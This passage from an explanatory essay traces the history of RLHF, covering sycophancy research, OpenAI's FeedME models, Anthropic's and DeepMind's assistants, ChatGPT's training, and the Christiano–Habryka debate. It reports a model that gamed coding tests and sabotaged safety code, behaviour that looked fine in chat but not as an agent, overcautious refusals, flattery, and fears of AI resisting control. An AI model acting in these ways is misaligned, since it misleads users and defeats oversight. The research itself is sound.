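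Paid labelers also favour responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues analysed human comparisons published by Anthropic and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred.

A slight preference among labelers can cause a large change in a model's behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia trace this to the average difference in reward between responses that agree with a user's mistaken belief and responses that correct it. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how. Suppose the starting model agrees 30 percent of the time and the reward model scores agreement 0.2 higher, which means labelers prefer it in only 55 percent of comparisons. With β at 0.1, agreement gets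 a weight of 0.3 × exp(2), or 2.2, against 0.7 for correction, so the best policy agrees 76 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which requires a reliable way to detect it.

Asking users whether they are satisfied makes flattery harder to find. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. In experiments with about 2,400 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve a quarrel, yet they trusted and preferred that model. Win rates don't include the opinions of people outside the conversation, who bear part of the harm.

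Chat tests can also miss failures that arise elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test program exit before it could report a failure. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), they report that the model also began to behave badly in unrelated ways, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 percent of trials. After ordinary RLHF on chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat tests but continued to behave badly when it worked as an agent.

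## From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI sold its customers different models from the ones it tested in the InstructGPT paper. Customers used the models through an API, which lets outside programs send text to a model and receive its response. Until late November 2022, the instruction-following models on the API were trained with supervised learning, although many people thought they were trained with RLHF.

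### The models that customers used

The model that customers tried in January 2021 had been trained only on demonstrations. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on the API and presented RLHF as their core technique. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI added that the models on the API used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe later.

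OpenAI eventually described the method, called FeedME (short for "Feedback Made Easy"), on a web page titled "Model index for researchers". FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model responses that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the relevant entries from the page, and *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) adds some of the starting models.

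| Model | Starting model | Method |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT in the paper | GPT-3 | Demonstrations, then PPO against a reward model |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | Not specified (described as an improvement on text-davinci-002) | PPO against a reward model |
| ChatGPT | A GPT-3.5 model | Demonstrations, then PPO against a reward model |

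The GPT-3.5 series started from code-davinci-002, a model trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of code.

FeedME discards most of the information in human ratings. Suppose labelers rate four responses 7, 6, 3 and 1. FeedME trains the model to imitate only the first, so the model never learns that the second was much better than the fourth. A reward model would learn from all six pairs of responses, and PPO would then make low-scoring responses less likely. FeedME also has no reward model to score new responses, so each further round needs new human ratings. It isn't RLHF in the sense of the InstructGPT paper, though some people count it as reinforcement learning because a model that repeatedly imitates its own best-rated responses moves towards higher ratings.

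*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, shows how far the mistake had spread. Its author had noticed that text-davinci-002 tended to fall into the same few responses, blamed RLHF in the title of an earlier post, and discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months before learning that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. RLHF may still have contributed to the behaviour. When asked which models had written the top-rated responses, Jan Leike said they came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 could have learned the same tendency from their responses.

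The first of these API models to go through PPO, text-davinci-003, came out on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Scale AI, which had supplied the human feedback, compared it with text-davinci-002 in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* In one test, the models labelled 250 restaurant and shop reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the new model was slightly worse, at 87.2 percent correct against 91.6. Without examples, its accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than the old model's and about equal to the old model's with examples. So the new model seems to have been better at working out the task from the prompt, but no better at doing it once examples had made it clear.

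The new model could also write rhyming verse, which the old one mostly failed to do. Its summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were about 65 percent longer, and when Scale asked for a single sentence, the new model averaged 42 words and the old one 23. Scale's tests were small and it had a stake in the result, and OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between the two models. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* also covers both models. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat such comparisons now, because OpenAI removed all three text-davinci models from the API on 4 January 2024, as it had announced in *GPT-4 API general availability*.

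### Assistants at Anthropic and DeepMind

InstructGPT's training prompts included few conversations. Two other companies were by then working on assistants that people could talk to.

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2021 that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and the InstructGPT paper adopted those words as its criteria. Two members of Askell's group wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a well-behaved assistant, 4,600 words in all, and placed them ahead of whatever the user typed. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The group did not yet train a policy by reinforcement learning.

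A prompt of that length takes up more than half of the 8,192 tokens the models could read at once. Askell and colleagues therefore trained a new model to behave as though the prompt were present. If C is the prompt and X is the text that follows, they minimised

KL(p(X | C) ‖ p_new(X))

so that the new model gives each text the probability that the old model gave it after reading C. They call this context distillation.

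They also asked when learning from comparisons beats imitation, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. Learning from comparisons did much better on tasks where answers range from poor to excellent, such as summaries. It made little difference on tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as whether a program passes its tests. This helps explain why RLHF suited assistants, since most requests they get have many acceptable answers of varying quality.

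In April 2022 Bai and colleagues added reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model, which offered two responses at every turn. In one version the worker asked for help and picked the more helpful response, and in the other the worker tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic started from the context-distilled model and, unlike OpenAI, used no human demonstrations at this stage.

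| Source of responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several responses, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | None |

For the last row, the researchers trained new reward models and policies on all the data about once a week for five weeks, each time giving the crowdworkers the new policies. They call this "online" training, but each round started afresh, so it was closer to a faster version of OpenAI's batches than to the continuous system of 2019.

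They tested the benefit by training two policies for helpfulness on equal amounts of data. One used 44,000 comparisons from the context-distilled model alone, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. This is cleaner evidence for collecting fresh comparisons than OpenAI's text projects had produced, because several things always changed at once in those projects. It doesn't show that the weekly retraining was necessary, though, because a third of the second policy's data came from best-of-n sampling.

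Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on one did far worse than chance at judging the other, presumably because the most helpful reply to a harmful request, such as one for help planning a bank robbery, is also the most harmful. Some early policies responded to any sensitive remark by recommending therapy. Bai and colleagues traced this to their own instructions to workers. Because workers had always picked the more harmful response, the comparisons taught the model what to avoid but contained few examples of a good reply to a bad request. Refusing was easy to learn and scored well. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain its objection and perhaps dissuade the person, and they concluded that workers should have picked the best response instead.

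DeepMind's assistant, Sparrow, dealt with the same conflict by splitting good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not giving financial advice and not making threats. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick the best of several responses, as in other projects. In a separate task, they asked each person to trick Sparrow into breaking one assigned rule. They trained one reward model on the preferences and another to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. Sparrow could also search with Google and show the passage it relied on, much as WebGPT had.

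DeepMind trained the policy with A2C, the algorithm used in the 2017 Atari experiments, and a KL penalty. The model played both the user and the assistant during training, so it trained on conversations nobody had written. To save memory, the policy, the value function, the reference model and the reward models shared the lower 64 layers of one 70-billion-parameter network, and each had its own copy of the top 16.

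When answering, the best version of Sparrow wrote eight candidate responses and chose the one with the highest value of

exp(p) / (exp(p) + exp(p̄)) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

where p is the preference score, p̄ is the average preference score and qᵢ is the estimated probability that the response obeys rule i. The second factor is more lenient than it looks. With 23 rules, a response that is 99 percent likely to break one of them and certain to obey the rest gets 0.01^(1/23), or 0.82. If its preference score is one point above average, its total is 0.73 × 0.82, or 0.60, which beats an average response that breaks nothing and scores 0.50.

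Even so, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded only 8 percent of the time. When Sparrow gave evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported in 78 percent of cases. Training on preferences alone had made the model more popular but also more likely to break rules, and adding the rule scores reversed the increase in rule-breaking. Sparrow did not get better at following the rules about stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters, and Sparrow could find persuasive support on the web for answers that broke them.

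Neither company had opened its assistant to the general public when ChatGPT appeared.

### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

ChatGPT's training followed the same order as InstructGPT's, with conversations in place of single prompts. According to OpenAI's announcement, it went as follows:

1. People whom the company calls trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could look at suggestions from a model while they wrote.
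2. OpenAI rewrote the InstructGPT data as dialogue and mixed it with the new conversations. A model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, learned to imitate the result.
3. Trainers chatted with the model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them.
4. A reward model learned from the rankings, and PPO trained the policy against it. OpenAI went through the process several times.

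The repetition and the ranking of messages in context both resemble what Anthropic had published in April, though the announcement doesn't mention Anthropic's work.

OpenAI also changed how it handled refusals, having put off the question of teaching them when it trained InstructGPT. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in *MIT Technology Review*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT. Leike told Heaven that the model was supposed to refuse certain tasks, ask about unclear requests and not claim to be human. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said it had learned to refuse through training on people's preferences. Nobody had required its stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but it arose in the same way because raters ranked responses containing it highly.

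OpenAI illustrated the improvement with one example of its own choosing, a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT answered that Columbus had died in 1506, then described an imaginary visit.

In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged ChatGPT's remaining faults and traced several of them to the training. ChatGPT was too wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked thorough. It made things up partly because demonstrations teach a model to answer as a person would, even when the model lacks the person's information. If a trainer writes down the date of a battle, a model without that information learns to state a date anyway. Reinforcement learning did not correct this because it had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made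 it decline questions it could have answered.

ChatGPT also tended to guess what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked. One would expect this if trainers ranked single messages without seeing how the conversation would continue.

OpenAI never released a paper on ChatGPT as detailed as the InstructGPT paper. It has not disclosed the size of the model or the reward model, the number of conversations, rankings or rounds of training, the instructions to trainers, or how often trainers agreed with each other. It also hasn't said how strong the KL penalty was or whether it kept mixing in pretraining text. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* reports that OpenAI hired hundreds of people to try an early version and suggest improvements, far more than the 40 or so labelers who worked on InstructGPT. OpenAI has not published win rates against text-davinci-003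 or against a version trained on conversations alone, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

### Why ChatGPT succeeded

MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports that, by some estimates, ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023, two months after its release. Its makers had thought of it as a research preview and had expected far fewer users. Leike told Heaven that they did not understand what was driving its popularity.

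Heaven calls RLHF ChatGPT's "secret sauce", but the people interviewed mostly emphasized other factors. John Schulman said that ChatGPT did not differ much from earlier models on standard benchmarks but was more accessible and easier to use. Leike noted that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Liam Fedus credited the conversational data. These explanations overlap with RLHF, however. Schulman also said that ChatGPT was quicker to infer what people wanted, which is largely the purpose of training on comparisons.

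A good pretrained model with RLHF was clearly not enough by itself to produce a sensation. OpenAI had released text-davinci-003 two days before ChatGPT, which allows a rough comparison. It came from the same series of models and had also been trained with PPO, but it was available through the API, without a free chat page, and never drew a comparable audience. Anthropic and DeepMind had also used RLHF on conversations months before.

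Free public access was not enough to make a chatbot popular either. Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot trained without reinforcement learning, to the American public in August 2022, but it never became very popular. In November Meta released Galactica and soon withdrew it after complaints that it invented facts. The New York Times contrasts Galactica with ChatGPT to show what human feedback adds. The contrast is suggestive at best, because Meta trained Galactica mainly on scientific writing and did not design it as a general assistant.

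Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Google when ChatGPT came out, gives RLHF much more of the credit. In October 2026 the Canadian technology site BetaKit reported him as saying that RLHF had made it possible to release today's chatbots to the public and had given OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. Google's dialogue model, LaMDA, had used supervised training and ranking but not reinforcement learning.

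Hinton's claim is about what made a release possible, not why people liked the product, and OpenAI's account of its decision partly supports it. Agarwal told Heaven that the model's learned refusals were one reason the risk seemed acceptable. Schulman said the company went ahead after limited tests suggested the model was somewhat more factual and safer than others. A company that opens a chatbot to everyone has to worry about its worst responses as well as its typical ones. Human feedback probably mattered most in preventing the worst responses, while the pretrained model supplied the ability and the free chat page brought in the public. It is harder to say whether supervised training on good conversations would have made the model safe enough to release, and that question became part of a larger argument.

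### Did safety research speed up commercial AI?

Christiano and others had developed RLHF largely for safety reasons. If it made public chatbots possible, it also helped start a commercial race, and some people worried about AI risk thought the work had done more harm than good. Christiano (2023) replied to them that January in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

According to the essay, Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype with language models in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to pursue. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for text in the first half of 2018 and a first version of iterated amplification by the end of that year. He later judged both estimates too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving led the team that completed the 2019 project, then left for DeepMind, where he later worked on Sparrow. Christiano then led the team until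 the start of 2021, by which time some of its members were applying the method to OpenAI's products.

His defence is that researchers have to solve the simple version of a problem before they can make progress on the hard one. Before 2017, he writes, most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. Debate and recursive reward modelling need the same techniques. A working system also lets people observe failures they could otherwise only argue about.

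Critics charged that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. Christiano answered that its commercial effect was small, because imitation worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He added that holding back useful methods might only delay progress until people noticed what the models could do, and then make it more abrupt. Critics also objected that RLHF hides a model's faults without removing them. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that companies unable to use it would patch the same faults in cruder ways. He accepted that most of the benefits he claimed would disappear if training on human evaluations could not work, but he did not find the arguments for that convincing.

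In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the point about profit. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also complained that defenders of the work were inconsistent, calling it valuable because others might not do it and harmless because others would. Christiano answered that others would have done it later, so the benefit was starting sooner on the next problem. He pointed to the large improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, thought the step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 was modest, and believed ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with supervised training on good dialogues.

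Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than it had seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money would go to companies trying directly to build such systems. He was more troubled that Google and Microsoft were now racing each other. Nobody can check these guesses, and they cover the whole release, so RLHF's share of the effect would be smaller.

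In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies to users. Habryka cited an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it on conversations without RLHF. If the guess was right, he argued, the result suggested that RLHF had made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one, though he allowed that Microsoft might still fix the problem with more supervised training. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not. RLHF may improve good responses only modestly but do more to prevent bad ones, a suggestion that fits both views and OpenAI's reasons for releasing ChatGPT. Sydney is weak evidence for any of this as long as outsiders can only guess how it was trained.

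Christiano conceded that most methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well with models the size of GPT-3. He had expected debate and splitting up tasks to give interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. He accepted that researchers could therefore have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. He also thought critics had a better case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all than against RLHF.

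In October 2026 Christiano told reporters that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit. He had already written in 2023 that simple versions would run into trouble, because the consequences of an action are hard to judge and because a system might behave well until people could no longer correct it. But he now thinks there is much less time to find a replacement. He said there was a real chance that within 6 to 18 months there would be AI systems that humanity would struggle to stop if they resisted control. He put the odds of success for his own non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, closer to 10 percent than to 50. The case for developing RLHF early was that it would lead to better methods. That case is much weaker if RLHF breaks down before those methods are ready, even if ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by only a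 few weeks.
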